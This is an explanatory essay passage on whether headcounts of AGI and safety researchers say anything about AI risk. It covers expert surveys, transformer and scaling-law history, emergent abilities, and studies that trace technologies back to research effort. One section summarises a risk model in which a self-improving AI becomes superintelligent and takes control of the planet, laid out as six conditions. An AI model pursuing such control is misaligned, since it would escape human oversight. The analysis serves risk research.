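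China illustrates how much this matters. The 2020 census found five AGI projects led from China. CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, instead looked for papers from 2018 to 2022 by China-affiliated scientists on possible steps towards AGI, such as memory, reasoning and brain-inspired hardware. It found 850, with more than 2,000 authors. Only 61 discussed AGI without tackling a specific problem, so a search limited to the general topic would have missed most of the collection. CSET's researchers chose the papers by hand, and admitted that the topic was "intrinsically ill-suited to measurement", with no clear line between innovative and routine work. They did not focus on language models, so they may also have missed important work.

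According to a forum post by van der Weij, 23% of respondents to a survey for the AAAI's 2025 report put the direct pursuit of AGI ahead of designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 77% chose the reverse. That 23% is a large minority for a goal that JASON had described as a small branch of the field. But the question was about priorities, and some of those respondents may not work on AGI themselves.

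| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Projects aiming at AGI in 2020 | 72 |
| AGI projects led from China in 2020 | 5 |
| Authors of Chinese papers on possible steps towards AGI, 2018–2022 | more than 2,000 |
| Papers on foundation models | about 6,500 |
| AAAI respondents who put the direct pursuit of AGI first | 23% |

These figures measure different things, and there is no reasonable way to convert one into another. Still, it would be hard to argue in 2026 that almost no one is trying to build AGI.

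### If the count goes up

Anyone who thought AI was safer because few people worked on AGI now has a reason to think it more dangerous. By the rules of probability, a person's estimate of the risk before learning how many people work on AGI should equal the average of the estimates they would hold after learning each possible number, weighted by how likely they think each number is.

If learning that there are few AGI researchers would lower someone's estimate of the risk, learning that there are many should raise it. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20%, thinks it 60% likely that there are few AGI researchers, and would lower their estimate to 2% on learning that there are few. For the probability-weighted average to be 20%, learning that there are many would have to raise their estimate to (20% − 0.6 × 2%) / 0.4 = 47%.

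The same arithmetic limits how reassuring the low count could have been. By 2017 most people who followed AI already knew that AGI research was a small part of the field. If someone was 90% sure of this beforehand, confirming it could not lower their probability of catastrophe from 20% to below 11%, even if the opposite finding would have raised it to 100%. Any further reassurance must have come from something else, such as a belief that AGI was very difficult.

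Some of the change is in the label rather than the research. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 39 projects, separate from the 72, that professed an interest in AGI but showed little sign of working on it, and suggested that some were using the term to attract attention. A company that starts to call its chatbot a step towards AGI hasn't necessarily changed its research. But if labels are unreliable now, they were also unreliable in 2017, so the field may not have been as small as it looked then.

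These years also tested the more careful version of the headcount argument, which is that researchers will move into AGI before it becomes dangerous. GCRI counted 70 projects in 2017 and 72 in 2020, so the count would not have helped anyone predict GPT-3. But GPT-3 was not a catastrophe, and a defender could say that the rapid growth of AGI companies since then is the warning we should expect if the argument is right. That defence seems fair, but it means that the headcount is no longer reassuring.

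### Counting safety researchers

Some people who worry about AI infer the opposite, that the risk is high because few people work on safety. The 2020 census offers some support for this. Of the 72 projects, 18 had dedicated efforts to make AGI safe, 12 acknowledged the issue without such efforts, and 4 dismissed it. The researchers could not identify a public position for the other 38, though some may have been working on safety privately. Counting projects equally is somewhat misleading here too, since OpenAI and DeepMind were collaborating on safety research and were far larger than most of the rest.

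The size of the safety field, like that of the AGI field, depends on its definition. Two people could agree on what every researcher was doing and still give very different figures for the number working on safety. A narrow definition includes only people trying to control systems that might become more capable than their makers. A broad one also includes people who study privacy, security and adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool a model. Klinger and colleagues found that topics of this kind had grown in importance since the mid-2010s.

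A model of AI catastrophe by Barrett and Baum, which Fitzgerald and colleagues summarise, helps to show what the number can tell us. It concerns an AI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent and takes control of the planet. Six things must all happen for the result to be a catastrophe:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. Somebody builds the AI that begins the process.
3. Nobody contains it.
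4. People fail to give it safe goals.
5. It doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters it from pursuing its goals.

The total risk is the probability of the first condition, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The number of AGI researchers bears mainly on the second condition, while the number of safety researchers bears on the third, fourth and sixth. If a shortage of safety researchers raises the probability of the fourth condition from 40% to 80%, the total risk doubles. But it might double from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 10% to 20%, depending on the other five conditions, so a small safety field can't show by itself that the risk is high.

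The number of safety researchers needed also depends on how hard the problem is. A few hundred may be plenty if it is easy, but even many thousands may fail if it is hard enough. Companies may do some of the work outside the safety field, because they want models that follow instructions and don't embarrass them. They have less commercial reason to prepare for failures that no customer has yet seen, and ordinary product development is unlikely to deal with those by accident, so a small safety field is stronger evidence of risk from these failures than from others.

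A low count of safety researchers is better evidence about how to spend money than about how large the risk from AI is. An extra researcher probably achieves more in a small field than in a crowded one, which can be a good reason to fund safety work even for someone who thinks the risk is modest.

### What researchers believe

Another approach is to ask researchers what they expect. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, sent a one-question survey to 193 fellows of the AAAI, whom the society had honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. He asked when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

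Of the 80 fellows who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 6 (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never, based on the percentages in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Etzioni published the results in an article whose headline was that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected to Etzioni's survey in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", even though he was among the best-known people warning of the risk. They wrote that the same replies could have supported a headline that 75% of experts thought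 superintelligence inevitable. They also rejected Etzioni's assumption that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon, since by that standard people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Etzioni replied that statements about AI risk should rest on data, that his survey had supplied such data, and that time would tell who was right.

Dafoe and Russell were right about the question, but their favoured evidence was thin. They cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or very badly for humanity. Walsh (2017) reports in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that only 29 of the 100 took part, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people.

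Walsh found another problem with that survey, which Bostrom ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller. Of the 170 people who answered across all its groups, 72 had attended a conference on AGI. These attendees were more likely to reply than the other people surveyed, and they typically expected human-level AI sooner. Walsh therefore surveyed 200 authors from two mainstream AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. He asked when there would be a 50% chance of a computer that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2061 for the AI researchers and 2065 for the roboticists, compared with 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

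People who think AGI is achievable are more likely to join the AGI field, so the size of the field partly reflects how many people hold that opinion. A small AGI field and a survey showing that mainstream researchers are sceptical are therefore not independent reasons to think that AGI is far off.

The AAAI's 2025 panel asked a question closer to the main disagreement, which is about method. Of the 475 people it surveyed, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The panel's report listed weaknesses including poor long-term planning, an inability to keep learning, and the lack of a structured memory for events.

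Respondents could choose which themes to answer questions on, and *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the report, says that 36% answered the questions on its theme. If a similar proportion answered the questions on AGI, the headline figure is 76% of only about 170 people. By van der Weij's account, 67% of all respondents were academics and only 19% worked for companies, so few could have seen unpublished results from frontier developers. An advantage of surveying academics is that they usually have less of a financial stake in the answer.

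Such surveys are probably most informative about the present, because researchers know where current systems fail. They are weaker evidence about how long those failures will last. The respondents answered before any of today's leading models existed. The wording is also ambiguous. If a developer gives a language model a lasting memory and the model then improves greatly with more computing power, some people will call that scaling and others a new approach.

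The question was also about AGI, and a researcher who doubts that scaling will produce AGI may still expect it to produce something dangerous.

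## Scaling experiments and the rise of general-purpose models

Today's general-purpose models descend from a system for translating English into German and French. Five papers, published from 2017 to 2022, cover most of the steps in between. Current models do far better on nearly everything those papers tested, but the papers are still good evidence on whether general ability has to come from people who study general intelligence.

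### A better translation system

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. Most of its eight authors worked at Google. The leading translation systems of the time generally read a sentence one word at a time, updating a running summary as they went. This was slow, because the computer couldn't start on the tenth word until it had finished the ninth, and it made connections between distant words hard to track.

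A transformer can process all the words of a text at once. For each word it calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with every word's key, and uses the results as weights in an average of the values:

output = sum over all words of w × v, where w = softmax(q·k / √d)

Here q·k is large when the query matches the key, d is the length of the lists q and k, and softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. In "the bank raised its rates", for example, most of the weight for "its" might go to "bank". The network learns these matches in training.

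The largest version scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, more than 2 points above the previous record on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. On English to French it scored 41.8, a record for a single model, after training for three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Earlier leading systems had generally needed much more computation.

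Vaswani and colleagues also tried the design on working out the grammatical structure of sentences. With hardly any adjustment, it beat nearly every specialised system that researchers had reported. They planned to try images, audio and video next. But at this stage only the design was general, and each task still needed its own model, trained on its own examples.

### Predicting the next word

Radford, Wu and four colleagues, all at OpenAI, used one trained model for many tasks in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). They wrote that AI systems were "narrow experts rather than competent generalists", and suspected this was largely because each system was usually trained on a single task.

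Their model, GPT-2, was a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. This broad first stage of training is called pretraining. To get varied text of reasonable quality, they collected pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up.

A model can predict text fairly well by learning which words tend to occur together. To do better, it has to learn whatever else helps. The next token depends on arithmetic in a page of worked sums, on French in a French lesson, and perhaps on where each suspect was during the crime near the end of a detective story. If the text is varied enough, a single training objective rewards a very large number of skills.

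The text can also specify the task. Radford and colleagues found examples of translation throughout their data. In one, someone complains about the word "perfume" and says they prefer the French "parfum". A model that learns to continue such passages has begun to learn translation, although nobody labelled them as translation.

They then tested GPT-2 on tasks for which it had no special training:

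- It scored 55 on a test of answering questions about a passage, on which people score about 89. That matched or beat three of four comparison systems, which had learned from more than 127,000 examples.
- It scored 11.5 on BLEU for French to English, against 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations. The researchers had tried to remove all foreign-language pages, and only about 10 megabytes of French had slipped through.
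- When they added "TL;DR:" to the end of a news article, it wrote a summary, but the summaries scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.
- It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. The smallest version they trained got no more than 1%.

Most of these results were poor, and Radford and colleagues said that GPT-2's performance without special training was still far from usable. They noted that it often relied on simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with any name in the passage. But it could make some attempt at all of these tasks, and larger versions did better. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would hold back the full model at first for fear of malicious use.

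### The scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how much better larger models were. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Nearly all of the paper's ten authors were at OpenAI.

The researchers measured the loss, which is a score for how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of 100% gives a loss of 0, and 5% gives a loss of about 3. They averaged this over a large amount of text that the model had not been trained on.

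The loss fell along a remarkably regular curve. For a model of the best size for its compute,

L = (k / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and k is a constant. Multiplying the compute by 10 multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%.

| Increase in compute | Loss compared with before | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.97 | 3% |
| 10 times | 0.89 | 11% |
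| 100 times | 0.79 | 21% |
| 1,000 times | 0.71 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.50 | 50% |

These improvements are small for the amount of compute they require. If the loss starts at 3, using ten times the compute lowers it to 2.67, which raises the typical probability of the correct token from 5% to about 7%. But the trend held over about eight orders of magnitude of compute, and a company could use it to estimate how well a larger model would perform before paying to train it.

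Kaplan and colleagues also found that the shape of the network had little effect on performance. When they held the number of parameters fixed, varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. Within this family of models, researchers could fairly reliably substitute more computing power for clever design.

Calling this formula a law is a bit of an overstatement. It implies that the loss would eventually approach zero, which can't happen because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues said that the curve must flatten at some point. A textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), adds a minimum loss to the formula and describes the result as a local empirical model, because the slope can differ between experiments.

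### GPT-3 and a correction

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), a paper with 31 authors, described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. The researchers reported using much the same training method as before, but with a larger model, more data and longer training.

The main finding of "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020) was that GPT-3 could learn a task from examples in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. If a user wrote a few English words with their French translations and then added another English word, GPT-3 would continue the pattern. Its parameters did not change, so it did not retain what it had learned for the next user. Before then, adapting a model to a new task had usually required further training on thousands of examples.

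GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85 with several on the reading test where GPT-2 had scored 55. Its accuracy on a set of trivia questions rose from 64.3% with no examples to 71.2% with several, matching or beating specially trained models that also had to answer from memory. It could do three-digit arithmetic, unscramble words and write news stories that people struggled to distinguish from human-written ones. It did badly on some tests of reading comprehension and of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

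Seeing examples of a task tended to raise larger models' scores more than smaller models' scores, so scaling was improving the ability to pick up new tasks as well as performance on familiar ones.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that developers had been scaling inefficiently. The 22 authors, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

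L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a model of limited size and a limited amount of data, so making one of them tiny is wasteful if the other is still large.

Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that, with ten times the compute, developers train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. They thought the earlier experiments had gone wrong partly because every run, regardless of length, used the same schedule for reducing the size of the training adjustments, which made short runs perform worse than they could have.

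DeepMind researchers tested their scaling rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had used about the same compute with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher, and cost less to run because it was smaller.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate the work, partly reconstructed the data, and disputed the reported confidence intervals. That dispute matters less than the fact that much of the industry spent two years following the best-known scaling law, which was a poor guide to allocating a compute budget. Forecasts based on these curves deserve some caution, even when the curves are smooth.

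| Paper | Year | Authors | Largest new model, in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues | 2017 | 8 | 213 million |
| Radford and colleagues | 2019 | 6 | 1.5 billion |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 2020 | 10 | 1.5 billion |
| Brown and colleagues | 2020 | 31 | 175 billion |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 2022 | 22 | 70 billion |

Several of the OpenAI researchers appear on more than one paper, so the table covers only 62 different people. Most of them would have fallen under language processing in JASON's list of subfields.

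### Why loss doesn't reveal the next skill

The scaling laws predict average loss, but people who worry about AI want to know about particular abilities. Average loss can be predictable even when particular abilities are not, because a large improvement in one ability may barely change the average. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model goes from hopeless to nearly perfect at sums, so that its loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.1. This lowers its average loss by about 0.0005, which nobody would notice on a graph.

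In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which an ability seemed to appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. GPT-3 models were close to useless at three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached about 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA models needed 68 billion.

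One of their cases is a reason to be cautious about expert explanations of failure. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suggested that its design or training objective might be responsible, and proposed a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the same test with a design much like GPT-3's and roughly eight times the compute.

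Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came largely from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. Steady improvement then looks like a sudden leap. According to Quanta Magazine, when the three researchers gave credit for partly correct answers, the ability to add improved gradually and predictably.

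Wei and colleagues had noticed part of this. In six tasks, the loss on the correct answer was already improving while the score was still near chance. But they thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred in multiple-choice tests, which don't require a model to get a long answer entirely right.

Later experiments suggest that scoring explains some jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models gave the correct choice, which can change smoothly, and still found a turning point once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs with different random starting points. On an addition task, the runs fell into separate clusters of success and failure even on a continuous measure.

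In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each size. One task was to recognize a repeating sequence and continue it. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All the models in the two largest sizes learned it abruptly, but at different points in training.

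The change coincided with the model learning which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a version saved just before the change, that version gained most of the ability. This is strong evidence that learning the attention patterns caused the change in these cases, though the models were tiny by current standards and the tasks were very simple.

Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a better measure can give earlier warning. But a forecaster has to know which ability to measure, and how good a model must be at it before anything important changes. Sometimes the all-or-nothing score is also what matters in practice. A program with one wrong line may not run, so a user may see no benefit from steady progress until the model gets every line right.

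### Training on problems with checkable answers

Developers now train models with reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. This works especially well when a computer can check the result, as with a maths problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and 4 of them reach the right answer. Training adjusts the parameters to make the steps in those 4 attempts more likely and the steps in the other 12 less likely. Repeating this over many problems can teach a model to break a task into parts, check its work and try another approach when it gets stuck. Nobody has to write out the solutions, and the model can find methods no person has shown it.

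Reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen if all 16 attempts fail, so pretraining first has to make the model good enough to succeed occasionally. Reinforcement learning can then improve an ability quickly without any change in the scaling curve for pretraining, which is another reason that curve is a poor guide to which skill comes next.

OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The model set records in software engineering, science, computer use and professional work, and scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. Many of these areas have large supplies of checkable problems. It is less clear how much training on such problems helps with tasks such as giving good advice, for which nobody can write a reliable automatic test.

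### Language models enter robotics

General-purpose models are also being used in long-established subfields such as robotics. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, built a benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot. It has ten household and industrial tasks, and the models can practise first. The firm had already worked with physical robot arms in its laboratory. Someone counting roboticists in 2017 would probably not have included the staff of a chatbot company.

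Specialists were still needed, however. Anthropic found in its robotics research that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but did much better when they supervised a controller already trained to handle the movements. Much of the physical skill still came from roboticists' methods, with the general model deciding what to do.

### The White House's three signs

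In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI was approaching. Their answers, which MIRI reproduces, fell into three groups, and each can now be compared with what happened.

One sign the researchers expected was that single systems would succeed at a gradually wider range of less structured tasks. The Council's example was a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person. This sign has largely appeared for tasks done on a computer, where one model can write software, browse the web and do many kinds of professional work. Housecleaning is further behind. Anthropic found that leading models still couldn't control a humanoid robot without a controller trained in advance. The sign deserves half a mark, or perhaps a little more.

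One milestone was the unification of methods, meaning that a single method could handle applications that had previously needed several. This has happened, since translation, summarising, question answering and arithmetic each had their own systems before researchers tested GPT-3 on all four, and models of the same general kind now control robots.

**Progress on specific technical challenges.** Researchers most often mentioned transfer learning, or applying what a system has learned to new problems. GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in the prompt was a large step. ARC-AGI-3 is a stronger test, made up of unfamiliar games whose goals the player must work out without instructions. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This is strong evidence that the sign has appeared, although transfer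 to physical tasks is still weaker.

Two of the signs were already partly visible in 2020, when GPT-3 came out, although the number of AGI projects had barely changed. Anyone watching the signs would therefore have had better warning than anyone counting projects, but they would not have had a date. The signs had no thresholds, so a sceptic in 2020 could have pointed to GPT-3's failures and said that none of the signs had really appeared.

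The Council was also wrong about the route. General-purpose models came from expanding a narrow solution, which it had thought unpromising.

### How much intention and labour mattered

Much of the progression from machine translation to general-purpose models was deliberate. OpenAI's goal was to build AGI, and Radford and colleagues said on the first page of their paper that they wanted more general systems. They trained on varied data because they did not want to assume which tasks the model would perform. More compute spent on translation pairs alone would presumably have produced an excellent translator, not a general-purpose model.

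Targeted training also mattered. Wei and colleagues describe experiments in which developers fine-tuned models on many tasks written as instructions. This made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at around 100 billion parameters. The improvement required both the size and the extra training. With reinforcement learning, developers have even more control over what a model becomes good at, because they choose the problems it trains on.

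People other than these 62 also did some of the work. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that one participant in a workshop on GPT-3 compared training such a model to running a particle accelerator. Separate teams had to run the experiments, maintain the computers, develop the algorithms and look for problems. The GPT-2 acknowledgements include several Google staff, for help with training infrastructure, and the "many millions of people" who helped create its data. Frontier developers now employ thousands of people, and some of this labour presumably makes a difference.

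This history is consistent with a loose version of the premise that general intelligence requires people who aim at it, since some of the people who took the crucial steps wanted general systems. It counts against the stricter claim that such people need a separate field with its own methods, because OpenAI took its central design from a translation paper and tested its models on other researchers' language benchmarks.

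General-purpose models would probably have taken longer to develop if nobody had been trying to build AGI, since OpenAI was unusually willing to bet on scale, but how much longer is uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues' list of the largest models in early 2022 also includes ones from Google, from Microsoft and Nvidia, and from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, all with more than 100 billion parameters. Once OpenAI had published its method, ordinary commercial interest was enough to get others to follow it.

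## What other technologies show about predicting results from research effort

AI may be unusual in that a translation system led to general-purpose models. In other fields, it may be easier to predict results from what researchers are working on. The National Science and Technology Council suggested this in 2016 when it wrote that trends in publications and patents can often predict technology developments accurately. MIRI reproduces the passage, which is about monitoring AI.

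Predicting results from research effort could mean predicting how fast an existing technology will improve or which research will lead to something new. The headcount argument depends on the second kind of prediction, and the evidence that such predictions work is much weaker.

### Tracing technologies back to research

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense tried to find out which research had improved its weapons. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of specialists examined 20 recent weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including the Minuteman missile and the C-141 transport aircraft. The teams compared each with an older system that did roughly the same job, looked for science and technology that the older one had lacked, and traced it back to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the first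 work to test it. They documented 710 events, going back no further than 1945.

Nearly all of the 710 events came from research with a military purpose. Judging by spending, about 40% of the useful knowledge should have come from research that the Department had not funded, but only 5% did. Only about two events, or 0.3%, came from undirected science, meaning research with no application in view.

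The shares of events that came from universities, companies and military laboratories matched their shares of applied-research funding to within a few percentage points. This finding supports the idea behind the headcount argument, because someone who knew how the Department divided its money could have predicted fairly well who would produce the useful results.

Many scientists disliked the study. According to Physics Today's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, federal research officials doubted that it was directly relevant to the usefulness of basic research in general. The National Science Foundation then paid for its own study, TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science). Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology reached almost the opposite conclusion to the earlier study's after tracing the origins of the contraceptive pill, the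 electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique in chemistry).

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Technologies | 20 military systems | 5 civilian innovations |
| Earliest research included | 1945 | 1850s |
| Share of events from undirected research | 0.3% | about 70% |

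The periods the two studies covered explain much of the gap. In TRACES, undirected research was most common 20 to 30 years before an innovation, and about 85% of it was complete ten years before. Its history of ferrites starts with crystal chemistry in 1895 and follows work on ceramics, telecommunications and magnetic theory, which peaked in the 1930s, up to the first commercial use in the early 1950s. Hindsight's cut-off would have excluded much of this history. But TRACES stopped when a technology first appeared, so it left out later improvements, which probably owed more to practical engineering.

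The two groups also classified events differently. Each TRACES team used its own judgement, and could count the creation of a new material as undirected research where Hindsight would have counted it as technology. Each study's result also favoured its sponsor's budget. Neither percentage is very reliable as a general figure.

Another weakness of counting events is that it treats them all as equally important. Project Hindsight's final report singles out a few groups of scientific events that many systems relied on, including transistors and inertial guidance. Most of that research was not tied to any particular weapon, though the people guiding it knew what design engineers needed. The report accepts that people looking for a better amplifier would hardly have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics.

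Hindsight also found a forecasting failure. Before work began on at least three of the systems, the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141, the Department received incorrect assurances that the necessary science and technology already existed. About 41% of the events behind Lance occurred after development had started. The engineers knew exactly what they were trying to build, but they had extrapolated from experience and misjudged how much research remained.

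### Medical advances

The physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps worried that the government would apply the lessons of weapons research to medicine, and in 1976 they published a study of their own. *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) describes their method. Physicians suggested the most important recent advances in heart and lung medicine, and specialists voted for a top ten. Comroe and Dripps listed 137 bodies of knowledge that these advances had needed, such as blood typing and anticoagulants for open-heart surgery. They then examined about 4,000 articles and selected 529 as key.

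Of the key articles, 41% had no clinical aim. If anything, this is an underestimate, because Comroe and Dripps counted research as clinical if its authors even briefly mentioned an interest in a disease. They also classed 62% of the articles as basic research, but they defined that broadly, to include any search for the mechanism behind an effect, even the mechanism of a disease. The 41% figure is more relevant to the headcount argument, which concerns what researchers are trying to do.

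In 1987, Richard Smith, who later edited the medical journal BMJ, called the study unscientific. He complained that Comroe and Dripps had not explained how they chose the physicians or counted the votes. Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the study for newborn intensive care but couldn't.

Part of the trouble was deciding what to count as key research. Doctors had known for some time that giving steroids before a premature birth helps the baby's lungs mature, but the treatment became widespread only after researchers combined the results of several trials. The statistical method for combining trials was therefore essential too. If statistics counts, it is hard to say why engineering shouldn't, so the list has no obvious end.

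Grant and colleagues traced citations instead. They started with recent papers on five advances, found the papers these cited, kept the most cited 5%, and repeated the process until they had four generations of papers. By this method, only 2–21% of the research was basic. But according to Speaking of Research's *In defense of "The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science"* (2010), they had classified papers by journal, and the largest category, with about 40% of papers, was "unknown". Speaking of Research campaigns for animal experiments, so it has an interest in showing that basic biology is valuable, but Grant told the group he had come to think his classification was too crude.

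Nobody has a reliable percentage for medicine, but a census of heart surgeons would have missed many of the people who made open-heart surgery possible, such as those who worked on blood typing.

### Starting from the funding

All these researchers worked backwards from successes. A forecaster has to start with the effort instead, as Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) did in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

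Azoulay and his co-authors used NIH's funding rules as a natural experiment to estimate the effect of extra money on patents. Simply comparing well-funded areas with poorly funded ones could mislead, because NIH may give more money to areas that already look promising, and those might produce more patents anyway. Under the rules, panels organised by scientific topic rank the applications, and separate institutes, mostly organised by disease, fund them until their money runs out. One application can therefore be funded while another of similar quality is not, because the second faced stronger competition in its panel or went to an institute with less to spend that year.

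An additional $10 million for a research area led to 3.1 more patents by private companies. Basic and applied grants were about equally likely to help generate patents. Roughly half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address.

This finding only partly supports predicting results from how research effort is divided. With dozens of diseases to choose from, a grant label that is right half the time is far better than chance. But if each disease gains about as many patents from other diseases' grants as it loses to them, about half of the patents for a typical disease come from grants for something else, and counting only that disease's researchers would miss them. Patents are also an intermediate result, since many never lead to a treatment.

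*Research Funding as an Investment* (1986), a report by the US Congress' Office of Technology Assessment, says economists had found a strong positive correlation between research spending and economic growth, but no reliable formula for predicting the benefits of future spending. Innovations often depended on research that was decades old and from seemingly unrelated fields. They also depended on taxes, regulation, competition and many other factors outside the laboratory.

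### What patents can predict

The best support for the Council's claim comes from Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, and his colleagues. They study how fast technologies improve on measures such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram. In 2015 Magee and Christopher Benson compared the improvement rates of 28 technologies with features of their patents.

The number of patents in a technology was a poor guide to how fast it improved. The average number of citations its patents received from other patents within three years of publication was much more informative. This average had a correlation of 0.76 with the improvement rate, so it accounted for about 58% of the variation between technologies. Benson and Magee found that it could predict improvement more than ten years ahead.

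Giorgio Triulzi, Jeff Alstott and Magee later tested more measures on 30 technologies and found a better predictor of how fast they improve, called centrality. Patents cite earlier patents, so they form a network linked by citations. A patent is central if many of the paths from older inventions to newer ones pass through it. Because citation habits differ between fields and periods, the researchers compared each patent's centrality with its centrality in randomly rewired networks. Technologies with more central patents tended to improve faster.

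Centrality probably works better than a count because a large, mature industry can file thousands of patents on small refinements, while a technology with central patents draws on advances in other fields and contributes to them. The same exchange between fields made it hard for Comroe and Dripps, or anyone else, to say which research led to which result.

Anuraag Singh, Triulzi and Magee then used the method to estimate improvement rates for 1,757 technologies, covering nearly all US patents. The estimates ranged from 2% a year, for technologies such as hair-removal devices, to 216%, for some kinds of networked information system. More than 80% of the technologies had estimated rates below 25%. Performance doubles in about three years at 25% a year and in about 35 years at 2%.

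The Council was therefore partly right. Patents can give a useful estimate of how fast a technology will improve if the forecaster looks at how they connect and doesn't just count them. But the method only works for technologies that already exist and that people patent. Like the scaling curves for language models, it gives a rate of improvement on a chosen measure but doesn't predict what the technology will be able to do next. Publication trends have their own problems, as the recent surge of AI papers on arXiv shows.

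### Nuclear fission and the Moon landing

Patents would have given almost no warning of nuclear fission. In the 1930s several laboratories were firing neutrons at uranium, then the heaviest known element, to try to make heavier ones. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome thought it had succeeded. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that one of the products was barium, whose atoms are little more than half as heavy as uranium's. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch then worked out that the uranium nucleus had split, releasing a great deal of energy.

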